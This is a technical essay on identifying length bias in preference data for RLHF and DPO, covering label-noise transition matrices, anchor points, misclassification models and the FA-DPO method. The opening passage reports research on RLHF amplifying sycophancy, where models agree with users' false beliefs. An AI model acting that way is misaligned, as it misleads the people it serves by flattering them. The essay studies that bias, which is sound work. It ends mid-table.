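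An overall win rate is only a rough guide to what a reward model learns, though. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) studies a bias towards answers that agree with the user's false beliefs. It proves that when the Bradley–Terry model fits, agreeing answers get the higher average reward exactly when their average log-odds against correcting answers are positive. The same mathematics applies to length. Suppose ten longer answers are each compared with the same short one. Nine of them get 60% of the votes, and the tenth gets 1%. The longer answers win 54% of the votes in total, but the one heavy loss pulls their average log-odds down to about −0.09, so their average reward is below that of the short answer.

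Some simulations model annotator bias as a reward term. In *ABC-Align* (2026), the true reward is a weighted sum of 20 features, and the biased labeller uses the same weights plus a fixed offset in a random direction. The experimenters know the size of the offset because they chose it, but someone who saw only this labeller's choices could at best recover the combined weights and couldn't tell which part was the offset.

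### Error that favours neither response

Errors can depend on length without favouring longer responses, as when tired annotators guess more often on long, uneven pairs. This symmetric error pulls q towards one half, so a reward model learns too small a reward gap between the two responses.

Suppose that in each of two pairs, the longer response's true reward is higher by 1. In the first pair, the responses are similar in length and annotators err 5% of the time in each direction, so the share of labels favoring the longer response is 0.708 and the reward model learns a gap of 0.89. In the second, one response is several times as long as the other and annotators err 30% of the time, so the share falls to 0.592 and the learned gap to 0.37.

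In the uneven pair, the error makes it look as if length had lowered the longer response's reward by 0.63. If the shorter response had been better by 1, the learned gap would have been −0.37, as if length had added 0.63. Symmetric error can therefore produce an apparent length effect in either direction, depending on whether longer or shorter responses are usually better. If longer responses are usually better in a dataset, the error would make the reward model underrate them.

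Symmetric error can't make the longer of two equally good answers win more than half the time. If p is one half, q is also one half, whatever the error rate. A recorded share of 0.69 between two such answers requires either a real preference for length or directional error, as in the middle row of the table.

Xu, Zeng and colleagues wrote pairs of answers with equal content and added authoritative-sounding clauses with no information to one answer in each pair. GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model acting as judge, preferred the elaborated answer every time. When they padded answers with obvious filler instead, it marked them down, so its bias was towards apparent substance. Random guessing could not have produced either result. Calling the first result an error still depends on a standard. Here the standard was the number of correct statements minus the number of incorrect ones, which the extra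 clauses did not change.

### What depends on the choice

The two worlds contain the same labels, but the right language model is different in each. When developers train a language model on the rewards, they keep it close to a reference model, usually an earlier version of the same model. They measure the distance by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero when the two models give every response the same probability. A number β sets how heavily the distance counts against the reward.

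Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, start from the known solution to this problem. The best possible model gives response y to prompt x the probability

π(y | x) = π_ref(y | x) exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x),

where π_ref is the reference model and Z(x) makes the probabilities add up to one. For two responses to the same prompt, Z(x) cancels, and the odds between them become

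π(y₁ | x)/π(y₂ | x) = π_ref(y₁ | x)/π_ref(y₂ | x) × exp((r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂))/β).

Adding c to the reward of y₁ therefore multiplies the odds of y₁ over y₂ by exp(c/β). Ferrara and colleagues derive this from their corollary for the case where y₂ is the same response without the attribute. With c = 0.8 and a typical β of 0.1, the factor is exp(8), or about 2,980. If the reference model were 100 times as likely to write the short version of an answer as the long one, the trained model would be about 30 times as likely to write the long one.

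In World A, this change is what the developers asked for, because people really value the length. In World B, the change comes entirely from annotators' mistakes, and it can outweigh real differences in quality. Suppose the shorter response is better by 0.5. Training on the true rewards would multiply its odds by exp(5), about 148. If the reward model adds 0.8 for length, training instead multiplies the longer response's odds by exp(3), about 20. When the reference model gives the two equal odds, training makes the longer response more likely whenever the shorter one is better by less than 0.8.

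These factors apply at the optimum, and real training can stop well short of it. In one experiment, Ferrara and colleagues simulated 60 annotators who were biased towards answers signed with certain names. When two answers differed only in the name, woman-coded names won with log-odds of 0.95. With β = 0.1, reaching the optimum would multiply the odds of a woman-coded name by about 13,400. After 1,000 training steps, a small language model's odds had risen by a factor of only about 27, which still raised its probability of signing with a woman-coded name from 0.498 to 0.964.

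Shapira and colleagues checked the direction of the effect with a simpler method, in which a language model writes several answers and a reward model picks the best. They divided the prompts into those where answers that agreed with the user's mistake had the higher average reward and those where answers that corrected it did. As the number of candidate answers grew, the chosen answers agreed with the mistake more often in the first group and less often in the second.

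Sycophancy is easier to study in such tests than length, because the facts show when the user is wrong. Length has no comparable check, though some tasks can supply one. *One Bias After Another* (2026) uses mathematics questions, which can have both short and long correct answers. It aims for a reward that does not depend on length when correctness is the same, so that a wrong answer never wins by being wordy. Few people would object to this aim when a correct answer is compared with a wrong one. When both answers are correct, however, any preference for the longer one counts as bias, although a student might want the extra steps.

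Ferrara and colleagues accept that somebody has to make this choice. By default, their method treats the shared tilt as bias and keeps the attribute about as common as it was in the reference model. Developers can instead set a target rate. One half is an obvious target for names in a signature, but nobody can say in general what share of answers should be long.

### Direct preference optimisation

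Direct preference optimisation (DPO) skips the separate reward model and trains the language model on the comparisons themselves. It might seem to avoid the problem, since there is no reward model to be misled. But Rafailov and colleagues derived DPO by rearranging the equation for the best possible model so that the reward is on the left:

r(x, y) = β log(π(y | x)/π_ref(y | x)) + β log Z(x).

The first term on the right is the implicit reward. It is positive when training has made a response more likely than it was under the reference model. The second term is the same for both responses to a prompt, so it cancels when the two are compared. DPO uses the difference between the two implicit rewards in the Bradley–Terry loss, in place of the difference between a reward model's scores.

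As with a reward model, the ideal fit makes this difference equal to the log-odds in the labels, d + c. The odds between the two responses then change by a factor of exp((d + c)/β), as they would with a perfectly fitted reward model and perfect optimisation. The language model learns the tilt directly, and developers have no separate scores to check for it.

Rafailov and colleagues prove that adding the same constant to the reward of every response to a prompt changes neither the best language model nor the predicted choices. A length bonus, however, goes to only one response in the pair, and the predicted choices stay the same only because a change in the annotators' tilt offsets it. Annotators play no part when the language model writes its answers, so nothing offsets the bonus then.

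A language model trained with DPO can learn a bias that all the annotators share because, as Ferrara and colleagues point out, such a bias depends only on the prompt and the response, which are the model's only inputs. When they trained a small model with DPO on MultiPref, its average answer grew from 289 to 385 tokens. This result is consistent with both a real preference for longer answers and annotator error that favors them.

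### Preferences and irrationality

An older, more general result is similar. In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) ask whether an observer who knows exactly how a person behaves in every situation can work out what the person wants. They describe the person by a reward function, which represents what the person wants, and a "planner", which turns those wants into actions and contains all the person's biases and mistakes. The observer sees only the resulting behaviour.

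Their first theorem is that any reward function is compatible with any behaviour, because one can always choose a planner that produces the observed behaviour whatever the person wants. For length, such a planner could describe an annotator who marks the longer response out of habit and would do the same if she hated long answers.

Preferring simple explanations does not reliably exclude such a planner, even though it seems contrived. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes the planner and the reward together. By that measure, some of the least sensible explanations are among the simplest. In one, the person wants nothing and acts from fixed habit. In another, he is perfectly rational and wants to do exactly what he does. Any sensible explanation also has a counterpart of about the same complexity, in which the person wants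 the opposite and reliably acts against his own wishes. These results assume a reasonable programming language. The further claim that sensible explanations are more complex than the least sensible ones is a conjecture supported by informal arguments.

The ambiguity about length is much narrower than the one Armstrong and Mindermann describe. They allow every possible planner, so every reward function remains possible. Here the annotators follow the Bradley–Terry model with a constant tilt, and only one number is in doubt. If length is the only source of error, comparisons between responses of equal length still correctly reveal differences in quality. The length case shows that the problem remains even under these strong assumptions about how annotators choose.

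We also can't choose between the two worlds by asking which is simpler. World A's length bonus takes a single number, and so does World B's error when it is described as a tilt of 0.8. World B looks more complicated in the table because its flip rate changes from row to row.

Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that inferring what people want takes "normative assumptions", meaning beliefs about likely wants and ordinary rationality that can't come from observation alone. One such assumption is the requirement that e₊ + e₋ be less than 1, which excludes the mirror image. Both worlds meet this requirement, so we can't use it to choose between them. The sum is 0 throughout World A and at most 0.47 in the three World B comparisons.

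## Which assumptions about the errors would make them identifiable?

To distinguish World A, where people really value length, from World B, where annotators choose longer responses by mistake, developers need a stronger assumption about the errors than e₊ + e₋ < 1. The usual assumption is class-dependent noise, which means that every comparison has the same two flip rates, one for each true label. Developers who can estimate these rates from a few comparisons can then use them for all the rest.

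*Neyman-Pearson multiclass classification under label noise via empirical likelihood* defends this assumption as a common pattern in crowdsourced labels. *Estimation of the Label-Noise Transition Matrix with Performance Guarantees via Selective Classification* (de Juan, Mazuelas and colleagues, 2026) reports that methods built on it have also worked on data whose noise varies from example to example. But when the feature is length, the assumption rules out the error that developers worry about.

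### Anchor points

An anchor point is a comparison whose true label is certain. If the longer response is certainly better, p = 1 and the formula for q reduces to q = 1 − e₊. If the shorter one is certainly better, p = 0 and q = e₋. Suppose annotators record the longer response 90% of the time on the first kind of anchor and 25% of the time on the second. Then e₊ = 0.1 and e₋ = 0.25, and a comparison with q = 0.69 has

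p = (0.69 − 0.25) / (1 − 0.1 − 0.25) = 0.68.

The anchor comparisons don't have to be known in advance. With class-dependent noise, q = e₋ + (1 − e₊ − e₋)p, so q rises with p, and the comparison with the highest recorded share also has the highest true share. *Provably End-to-end Label-noise Learning without Anchor Points* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2021) describes the standard procedure, which is to fit a model of q(x), find the example with the highest predicted probability for each label, and treat those examples as anchors.

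This works only if anchors exist. Suppose p never falls below 0.1 or rises above 0.9. With the same flip rates, q ranges from 0.315 to 0.835. A developer who treats these extremes as anchors will estimate e₋ = 0.315 and e₊ = 0.165, and will calculate p = 0.72 for the comparison above instead of 0.68. The developer cannot detect this mistake from the labels, because any e₋ up to 0.315 and any e₊ up to 0.165 would fit them.

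The Bradley–Terry model has no exact anchors, since the logistic function never reaches 0 or 1. It does have near-anchors, such as pairs whose rewards differ by 5, where the higher-reward response is truly preferred 99.3% of the time.

De Juan and colleagues calculate how much the difference matters. Their method selects a group of examples in which one label is as common as possible and estimates the flip rate from the whole group. If the true label goes the other way in 5% of that group, the flip rates above give the common label a recorded share of 0.868, so the estimate of e₊ is 0.13 instead of 0.10. Their general guarantee is looser, allowing an error of up to about 0.15 here, plus sampling error. More data doesn't remove this bias unless it also contains purer groups.

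Using a group also avoids having to estimate q precisely at a single point. The best possible error at a point shrinks in proportion to n^(−α/(2α + d)), where n is the number of examples, d is the number of features and α measures how smoothly q(x) changes. With α = 1 and ten features, halving this error takes about 4,000 times as much data. Halving the sampling error for a group that makes up a fixed share of the dataset takes four times as much.

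### Weaker conditions than anchor points

Irreducibility is the best-known substitute. Liu and colleagues call a distribution J irreducible with respect to a distribution H if J can't be written as a mixture that includes any share of H. Here J would be the comparisons in which the longer response is truly better, and H the comparisons in which annotators recorded the shorter one. If J contained a share of H, some of what looks like annotator error could equally be a real preference for the longer response.

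With two labels, the condition and its mirror image require p(x) to come arbitrarily close to 0 for some comparisons and to 1 for others. Irreducibility is a little weaker than requiring anchors, which must reach those values. The Bradley–Terry model can satisfy irreducibility if reward gaps have no upper limit. If no gap exceeds 3, p(x) stays between 0.047 and 0.953 and the condition fails.

Li, Liu and colleagues propose another substitute, which they call the sufficiently scattered condition. With three possible labels, we can draw each example's true-label probabilities as a point in a triangle, where the corners represent certainty. Anchor points sit at the corners. The new condition requires only that the points surround the disc that touches all three sides of the triangle, and that no rotated version of the triangle would enclose them equally well. In general, for C labels, the cone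 spanned by the probability vectors must contain every vector v that satisfies

v₁ + … + v_C ≥ √(C − 1) ‖v‖,

where ‖v‖ is the ordinary length of v. When this holds, the correct transition matrix is the one with the smallest volume that still fits the noisy labels.

With two preference labels, the inequality becomes v₁ + v₂ ≥ ‖v‖, which every vector with no negative entries satisfies, including (1, 0) and (0, 1). The cone can contain those two vectors only if the true label of some examples is certain, so the condition still requires anchors. Li, Liu and colleagues accordingly claim that the condition is weaker than requiring anchors only when there are more than two labels. Adding "tie" as a third true label would help a little. No comparison would need a certain label, but some would need one of the three labels ruled out completely.

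With two labels, the volume is 1 − e₊ − e₋, so minimizing it selects the largest flip rates that fit. In the example where q runs from 0.315 to 0.835, this gives the same wrong answer as mistaking the extremes for anchors.

In a 2021 experiment, Li, Liu and colleagues trained on the ten categories of CIFAR-10 photographs after switching 45% of the labels to another category. They then repeated the test after removing the 10% of photographs in each category most likely to be anchors. Accuracy fell from 78.94% to 53.96% with the method from *Are Anchor Points Really Indispensable in Label-Noise Learning?* (2019), which starts from approximate anchors and then adjusts its estimate, but only from 88.54% to 84.48% with the smallest-volume method. The smallest-volume method's advantage depends on having several categories, so it can't be expected to carry over to choices between two responses.

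### Anchors and length

Suppose a developer measures flip rates on pairs of equal length in which one response is obviously better, and finds that annotators err 10% of the time in each direction. The developer then applies these rates to a long–short pair with q = 0.69:

p = (0.69 − 0.1) / (1 − 0.1 − 0.1) = 0.74.

If the true rates for that pair are e₊ = 0 and e₋ = 0.38, as in the middle row of World B, the correct answer is 0.5, and the uncorrected 0.69 was closer to it than the corrected value.

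The developer therefore needs anchors at every length gap. Among pairs that differ by 300 words, the longer response must be certain to be better in some pairs, and the shorter one in others. Suppose that at this gap, annotators choose the longer response 38% of the time when the shorter one is better. The recorded share choosing the longer response will then never fall below 38%, and the developer can read the error rate from the pairs at that minimum. But the developer has to assume that the shorter response really is certain to be better in those pairs. If at least 38% of people truly prefer the longer response in every pair with that gap, the same minimum could occur without any error.

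The assumption is sometimes easy to accept, for instance when the longer response is badly wrong. But annotators may behave differently on such obvious pairs than on closer ones, as they do in World B. When the shorter response is better by 5 in reward, they record the longer one as preferred only 1.5% of the time. A developer who uses such pairs as anchors will estimate e₋ at 0.015 and calculate p = 0.685 for the pair with q = 0.69, although the true p in World B is 0.5.

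World A has the same labels, so the calculation would be the same, and its result there would be almost exactly right. Anchors at every length gap therefore detect errors that persist on obvious pairs, such as misclicks or a habit of accepting the longer response without reading it, but not errors that mostly affect close calls.

### Groups and parts

Several assumptions allow flip rates to vary within limits. The simplest is that they are constant within groups of examples. Liu and colleagues cite work that groups data by attributes such as age, gender or race. For length, the groups could be ranges of the length gap, such as 0 to 50 words and 50 to 100 words. Each group is then a separate class-dependent problem, whose two flip rates still have to be identified using anchors or some other assumption. Merging groups with different flip rates doesn't help, because a single pair of rates would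 be wrong for at least one of them.

Grouping comparisons by length gap would work if annotators accepted the longer response without reading at a rate that depended only on the gap. It would fail in World B because e₋ also varies with quality there. The three World B comparisons could fall in one group even though their flip rates are 0.25, 0.38 and 0.47. If a developer used 0.38 for all three, the calculated values of p would be 0.11, 0.50 and 0.77 instead of the true 0.27, 0.50 and 0.73. Grouping by quality as well would fix this, but the developer doesn't yet know the quality gaps.

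Instead of sorting examples into groups, Xia, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *Part-dependent Label Noise*, treat each one as a blend of parts. Every part has its own transition matrix, and the matrix for a whole example is a weighted average,

T(x) ≈ h₁(x)P¹ + … + h_r(x)P^r,

where r is the number of parts. The weights h come from the example itself. The method finds a set of parts from which it can approximately rebuild every example, and assumes that the weights for rebuilding an example are also the right weights for its flip rates. This leaves only the r part matrices unknown. Each anchor for a given true label supplies one equation about the corresponding row of those matrices, so the method needs at least r suitable anchors for each label.

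Suppose one part has e₋ = 0.02 and another has e₋ = 0.30. A comparison that is half of each would have e₋ = 0.16. This could describe length-driven error if the parts tracked the length gap, but they might not. The weights must add up to one, so they represent the proportions of the parts in an example but not their amount. An answer that gives three times as much advice as another in the same style could therefore have the same weights and the same flip rates. Adding the length gap as a feature might help, though developers would still need anchors across the range of gaps.

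Xia and colleagues acknowledge that the shared weights and the need for anchors might be strong assumptions, and they let the model adjust the resulting matrix during training. In 2020, with half of the CIFAR-10 labels wrong, their method was almost 10 percentage points more accurate than competing methods. That suggests it classifies photographs better, but it doesn't show that the weights would be right for preferences.

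*MIND* also builds T(x) as a weighted sum, but its network learns the hidden error types and searches its internal representation for regions, called anchor subspaces, where each type's matrix can be recovered from noisy labels. The method therefore doesn't need anchors among the raw examples, but it still needs some region where the labels reveal what annotators do when the true answer is clear. For errors that depend on length, that region would have to include long–short pairs.

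### Flip rates that vary smoothly

Annotators probably don't behave very differently when one response is 200 words longer than when it is 210 words longer. Cheng, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *Instance-Dependent Label-Noise Learning with Manifold-Regularized Transition Matrix Estimation*, build a method on this idea. During training, they add a penalty

Σ S_ij ‖T(x_i) − T(x_j)‖²,

where S_ij is 1 if two examples are close neighbours with the same noisy label, and 0 otherwise. The penalty discourages the model from giving similar examples very different flip rates.

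They expect T(x) to be uniquely determined with unlimited data, but give only an informal argument for this. Smoothness alone can't be enough. In World A nobody errs, so every comparison has the same transition matrix and the penalty is zero. World B's flip rates also change smoothly, so both worlds satisfy the assumption and, if anything, the penalty is lower in World A.

In practice, their method also selects examples whose more likely true label it treats as known, and learns the transition matrix from those. The selection relies on an upper bound on the flip rates, like the thresholds Cheng, Liu and colleagues proved in 2017. A smoothness assumption can then extend information from these examples to their neighbours, which is useful if the examples cover every length gap and the bound is correct.

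A related assumption is that an example and its two nearest neighbours have the same true label. If they also share the same flip rates, their three noisy labels can serve as three independent labels of one example. Liu and colleagues report that, in earlier work, the true labels matched for more than 99% of examples when the features were learned from clean labels, and for around 80% when they were learned from noisy ones.

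In preference data, the assumption that neighbouring examples share a true label would often fail, even for nearly identical comparisons, because the true label is itself random. If 60% of people truly prefer the longer response in each of three neighbouring comparisons, three independent true labels will all agree only 28% of the time (0.6³ + 0.4³). The assumption works better for photographs, where neighbours usually belong to the same category.

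### Causal assumptions

Yao and colleagues use information about how the data was generated. In a set of photographs of house numbers, for example, each number existed before someone put it on a plate and photographed it. The true label is therefore a cause of the image, so the images tend to cluster by label. A model can learn something about these clusters without labels, and grouping the examples this way leaves fewer transition matrices that can explain the noisy labels.

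Yao and colleagues demonstrate this on a toy dataset of two crescent-shaped clusters with 45% of the labels wrong. Their method recovers the clusters and the true labels by restricting each class to a curve. It also needs examples with reliable labels, which it selects as it trains, because the shape of the data doesn't determine which cluster has which label.

Preferences usually arise in the opposite order. A language model writes two responses, and then somebody prefers one, so the responses cause the true label. There is no reason for pairs in which the longer response is better to form one cluster and the remaining pairs another. The assumption might hold for a dataset in which someone writes a good answer to each prompt and then deliberately makes a worse one, because the intended label would exist before the second response.

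Li, Chang and colleagues (2024), in *Learning Causal Transition Matrix for Instance-dependent Label Noise*, let the example cause the true label, which is closer to how preferences arise. They divide each example into two components:

- The noise-resistant component determines the true label.
- The noise-sensitive component affects how annotators get the label wrong, but has no further effect on the true label once we know the noise-resistant component.

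A causal version of the transition matrix is provably identifiable if a method can recover the noise-sensitive component. The proof still assumes that the true label can be modeled, and the method models it by training on examples whose noisy labels it selects as reliable.

To apply this to length, we have to decide which component it belongs to. Putting it only in the noise-sensitive component assumes that people don't value length for its own sake, which is the main claim of World B. In World A, length helps determine the true label, so it belongs in the noise-resistant component. If length affects both preferences and errors, it doesn't fit the division.

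Training on examples that look reliable doesn't avoid this choice. In one such method, two networks select examples for each other that have small losses, meaning that the model already finds the recorded label likely. Once the networks have learned that annotators tend to choose longer responses, a mistaken choice of the longer response will often have a small loss and look reliable.

### Independent features

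Theorem 7 of Liu and colleagues uses features of the examples in place of additional noisy labels, and needs neither anchors nor extra annotators. It applies to a group of examples that share the same flip rates. The features must be disentangled, which here means independent of one another among examples with the same true label. They must also be informative, meaning that their distribution differs between the true labels. K such features are enough for K possible labels, so two are enough for a preference.

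Counting shows why this can work. Suppose both features are yes-or-no questions, such as whether the longer response has fewer factual errors and whether it answers the question more directly. Together with the noisy label, they give each comparison one of eight possible patterns. The frequencies of these patterns add up to one, so they supply seven independent numbers. There are also seven unknowns:

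- the overall share of true labels that favour the longer response;
- the two flip rates;
- how often each feature has the answer "yes" under each of the two true labels, which makes four more.

The theorem shows that the solution here is unique, except that the labels' names may be swapped. Having as many equations as unknowns would not guarantee this by itself.

If developers don't know which examples share flip rates, they need many more features. For G hidden groups and two labels, Liu and colleagues' sufficient condition is 4G − 1 features, or 39 for ten groups.

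A 2022 experiment on CIFAR-10 compared several sets of features. In the training data, 40% of the labels were wrong in a feature-dependent way. With features learned from these noisy labels, the estimated transition matrix was off by an average of 8.39 percentage points per entry. Using a method designed to disentangle features reduced the average error to 2.47 points.

Independence is hard to achieve because features of responses tend to be correlated. A strong language model tends to write answers that are both accurate and direct, so accuracy and directness would be correlated even among comparisons with the same true label. Detail, headings and apparent thoroughness all tend to increase with length. If annotators' errors also depend on length, the noisy label will be related to those features for reasons other than the true label.

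Developers could reduce the problem by working within a narrow range of length gaps and choosing features that are only weakly related to length. They would still have to interpret the result, because the calculation finds a hidden division of the comparisons into two kinds that explains why the features and the noisy label are associated. That division might separate longer responses that people truly prefer from those they don't, or longer responses that look thorough from those that don't.

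### Identification from the shape of a curve

Economists faced a similar problem in surveys. Hausman, Abrevaya and Scott-Morton (1998), in *Misclassification of the dependent variable in a discrete-response setting*, studied yes-or-no answers that interviewers or respondents sometimes get wrong, such as whether a person has changed jobs. Ordinary logistic regression then gives wrong coefficients even with unlimited data. Their remedy is to put the error rates into the model. In the notation used here, they fit

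q = e₋ + (1 − e₊ − e₋) F,

where F is an assumed curve, such as the logistic function of a weighted sum of the person's characteristics. They applied their methods to the Current Population Survey, a large US household survey, and estimated that reports of a job change were much more likely to be wrong than reports of no change.

Constant flip rates can be identified even without examples whose true preference is certain, because they change the curve's shape. The logistic curve flattens out at 0 and 1, but with flip rates e₋ and e₊ it flattens out at e₋ and 1 − e₊. If the true preference curve F is exactly logistic, even the middle of the observed curve gives information about where its ends are.

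For length, this could distinguish a constant tilt of 0.8 in the log-odds from a constant flip rate of e₋ = 0.38, because the two give the same label probabilities only when the responses are equally good.

| Quality gap | Log-odds with a constant tilt of 0.8 | Log-odds with a constant e₋ of 0.38 |
|---|---|---|
| −1 | −0.20 | 0.19 |
| 0 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| 1 | 1.80 | 1.61 |

Developers can use this difference by measuring quality gaps between answers of equal length, if annotators make no other errors in those comparisons. Suppose three long answers have the same length, and comparisons among them show that each is better than the last by 1 in reward. Annotators then compare all three with the same short answer. Under the constant tilt, the log-odds of preferring the long answer rise by 1 at each step. Under the constant flip rate, they rise by 0.61 and then by 0.81.

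If those steps of 1 are correct and the flip rate is constant, about 280 labels for each of the three comparisons would give an 80% chance of rejecting the constant tilt at the 5% level. But annotators might respond less strongly to quality when the lengths differ, which would shrink every step by the same proportion. Only the difference between 0.61 and 0.81 would then count as evidence of flips, and detecting it with the same probability would take about 6,000 labels per comparison.

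The conclusion also depends on the true preferences following the logistic curve exactly. Suppose nobody errs, 38% of people always want the longer answer, and the other 62% care only about quality and follow the Bradley–Terry model. Then

q = 0.38 + 0.62 σ(d),

where d is the quality gap. This is the same curve that the constant flip rate produces. A developer who assumes that a single Bradley–Terry curve describes everyone will mistake a real difference in taste for an error rate of 38%. Collecting more labels would only make the developer more confident.

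Hausman and colleagues also developed a method that doesn't assume a particular curve. But it can estimate the flip rates only from cases where p approaches 0 and 1, so it again requires anchors.

Even with the right curve, the error rates have to be unrelated to the features in the model. *Misclassification in Binary Choice Models* (Meyer and Mittag, 2014) covers both this case and errors that do depend on the features. If the flip rates are constant, every feature's effect on q is its effect on p multiplied by 1 − e₊ − e₋. With flip rates of 0.1 and 0.25, all effects shrink to 65% of their true size, but a feature that people don't care about still has no effect.

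Length-driven error breaks this rule. Suppose true preferences are evenly split at every length gap, e₊ is 0, and e₋ rises from 0.02 when the responses are nearly equal in length to 0.30 when one is a page longer. The recorded share then rises from 0.51 to 0.65, although length has no effect on p. Developers could allow for this by fitting separate flip rates at each length gap, if the rates stay constant as quality varies within a gap. FA-DPO, Xu, Ye and colleagues' method for learning flip rates along with preferences, also relies on assumptions about the form of the errors.

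In World B, the flip rate rises with quality within each length gap, by exactly the amount needed to produce a constant tilt. In the test with three long answers, the log-odds would rise by exactly 1 at each step, as they would if people truly valued length. Hausman and colleagues' model would fit these labels perfectly with both flip rates at zero and a length bonus of 0.8, even though some of the labels are wrong.

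## Can a model learn the flip rates and the rewards together?

Hausman and colleagues estimated two constant flip rates as part of a regression. Xu and colleagues propose FA-DPO (flipping-aware direct preference optimisation), which learns a separate flip rate for each comparison while training a language model. FA-DPO is a useful test case because it predicts flips partly from length.

### How FA-DPO works

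FA-DPO trains two models on the same noisy labels. One is the language model, whose implicit rewards predict which response people prefer. The other is a small flip model, which estimates how likely each label is to be a flip. If the language model gives the recorded choice probability p̂ and the flip model gives it flip rate ε, the loss for that comparison is

−log[(1 − ε)p̂ + ε(1 − p̂)].

The expression in brackets is the probability of seeing the recorded label, whether it is correct or a flip. When ε is 0, the loss reduces to the ordinary DPO loss.

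A positive flip rate limits the influence of labels that the language model gives a low probability. A label with a probability of 10% has a weight of 0.9 in the ordinary DPO training update, but a flip rate of ε = 0.2 reduces that weight to 0.21. At ε = 0.5 the label has no effect, and above that it pushes the language model towards the response that the annotator rejected.

The flip model is a logistic regression on six features of the pair:

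- the average length of the two responses and the absolute difference between their lengths;
- the average log-probability that the language model gives the two responses, and the absolute difference (a measure of perplexity, or how surprising the text is to the model);
- the average implicit reward of the two responses and the absolute difference, called the reward margin.

Xu and colleagues expect annotators to make more mistakes on long or unusual text because it is harder to read.

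Training starts with a warm-up, in which the language model learns from the noisy labels by ordinary DPO. The method then alternates between updating the flip model and updating the language model, keeping the other fixed each time. The warm-up relies on the tendency of neural networks to learn general patterns before they memorise mislabelled examples. In a test with 20% of labels flipped, accuracy was 97% to 99% with the warm-up and 77% to 85% without it.

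Earlier methods made simpler assumptions about the errors. *Provably Robust DPO* (2024) corrects the loss using one known flip rate for the whole dataset. *Robust Reinforcement Learning from Corrupted Human Feedback* (Bukharin, Hong and colleagues, 2024) treats wrong labels as rare outliers. Its guarantee requires the number of outliers to grow more slowly than the dataset, so it does not cover a constant error rate, such as one label in ten.

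### What the theorems assume

Xu and colleagues prove two main results. Their Theorem 4.3 assumes that the flip rates are correct, and concludes that training on noisy labels then has the same best solution as training on true labels. At that solution, the predicted share of labels for the longer response still equals q, so the language model must give the longer response the probability

(q − ε)/(1 − 2ε),

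which is the true p if ε is right. The proof excludes ε = 0.5.

Theorem 4.5 assumes instead that the language model already predicts true preferences exactly. Gradient descent on the flip model then converges quickly to the correct parameters. This makes sense, because anyone who knows p and q can solve for the flip rate:

ε = (q − p)/(1 − 2p).

The formula breaks down at p = 0.5, because flipping labels at the same rate in both directions leaves an even split unchanged. The proof therefore requires every true preference to be some minimum distance from 0.5, which excludes the close calls where a bias towards length matters most. It also establishes the required curvature only near the correct parameters, so training has to start close to them.

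Neither theorem shows that the two models can find the truth together. In an earlier example, annotators chose the longer response 70.8% of the time in a pair of similar length and 59.2% of the time in an uneven pair. FA-DPO can fit these labels in at least two ways:

| | Similar length: flip rate | Similar length: reward gap | Uneven length: flip rate | Uneven length: reward gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
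| More errors on uneven pairs | 5% | 1.00 | 30% | 1.00 |
| Weaker preference in uneven pairs | 1% | 0.91 | 1% | 0.38 |

Both rows predict the same labels, so they have the same loss. If training reached either row, updating one model while holding the other fixed would not improve the fit.

Each solution also has a counterpart in which ε is replaced by 1 − ε and the rewards are reversed. *Trust, Don't Trust, or Flip* (2026) describes the same symmetry in methods that learn both a reward and how much to trust each annotator, and notes that the two versions would train policies towards opposite goals. FA-DPO's warm-up normally avoids the reversed version by starting from a language model trained as if the labels were correct.

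But if the warm-up let the language model fit the noisy labels perfectly, the model would predict q for every comparison, and the best-fitting flip rate would be zero everywhere. FA-DPO therefore depends on starting the flip model after the language model has learned people's preferences but before it has learned the annotators' errors. That order of learning is plausible when mistakes are scattered. But a habit of choosing the longer response is a simple, general pattern, and the language model may learn it as early as any real preference.

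A real language model can't assign just any reward to any pair, and its limits might favour one solution over another. This would be identification by functional form, which again depends on the form being right. *Attention Limited Reward Learning* (2026) studies the related problem of evaluators whose attention varies, and argues that a richer model, a prior or more data would not fix the resulting error.

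### A flip model that cannot favour longer responses

FA-DPO's flip model can describe only symmetric error, because swapping the two responses doesn't change any of its six features. Xu and colleagues designed the features this way because the order of responses in a pair is arbitrary.

If annotators choose the longer of two equally good responses 69% of the time, the flip model cannot explain any of the excess over 50%, so the learned reward accounts for all of it.

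Any flips that the model does estimate then increase the length bonus it learns. With ε = 0.2, the language model must give the longer response a probability of (0.69 − 0.2)/0.6 = 0.82 to match the labels. This corresponds to a length bonus of 1.49, compared with 0.80 in ordinary DPO. In World B, where people don't value length, the correction would nearly double the mistake.

A flip model with a separate rate for each direction could describe World B. It could also describe World A, with both rates at zero, and the loss would be the same in both cases.

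Qu, Li and Yuan (2026), in *Metadata-Free Meta-Reweighted Direct Preference Optimization under Noisy Preference Labels*, do allow two flip rates for each comparison. Their method weights the training labels instead of estimating the rates directly. If g₊ is the weight on a label for the longer response and g₋ the weight on a label for the shorter, training recovers the true preferences when

log(g₊/g₋) = log(p/(1 − p)) − log(q/(1 − q)).

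For the equally good pair with q = 0.69, labels for the longer response should count 0.45 times as much as labels for the shorter one in World B, but equally in World A. Qu and colleagues prove that an ideal version of their method finds the right ratio, but that version chooses the weights by testing the trained model against the true preference probabilities, so it requires p in advance.

The practical version of the method replaces this test with a consistency check. It translates each prompt into Chinese and back into English, and chooses weights that keep the model's preferences stable under the change. The two responses, and therefore their lengths, stay the same, so a model that always favours the longer response would pass the check perfectly. The experiments flipped labels at random, so they don't show how the method would handle errors that favour length.

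### What the experiments tested

Xu and colleagues tested FA-DPO by flipping some of the labels in two public datasets, UltraFeedback and HH_Golden. UltraFeedback's labels come from an AI system's scores, and HH_Golden is a dialogue dataset in which the chosen and rejected answers are easy to tell apart. Before flipping any UltraFeedback labels, they removed pairs whose scores differed by 0.5 or less, which left 42,400 of the 61,100 training pairs.

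They chose which labels to flip with another logistic model built on the same family of features. They flipped a label whenever this model's flip probability exceeded 0.8, and adjusted the model to flip the desired share of pairs. In these runs they gave FA-DPO's own flip model only the length features, so that it would lack some of the information behind the flips.

They then measured accuracy as the share of clean test pairs in which the trained model gave the chosen answer the higher implicit reward. They compared their method with ordinary DPO and four variants, three of them designed for noisy labels.

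| Model and dataset | Labels flipped | FA-DPO | Best alternative |
|---|---|---|---|
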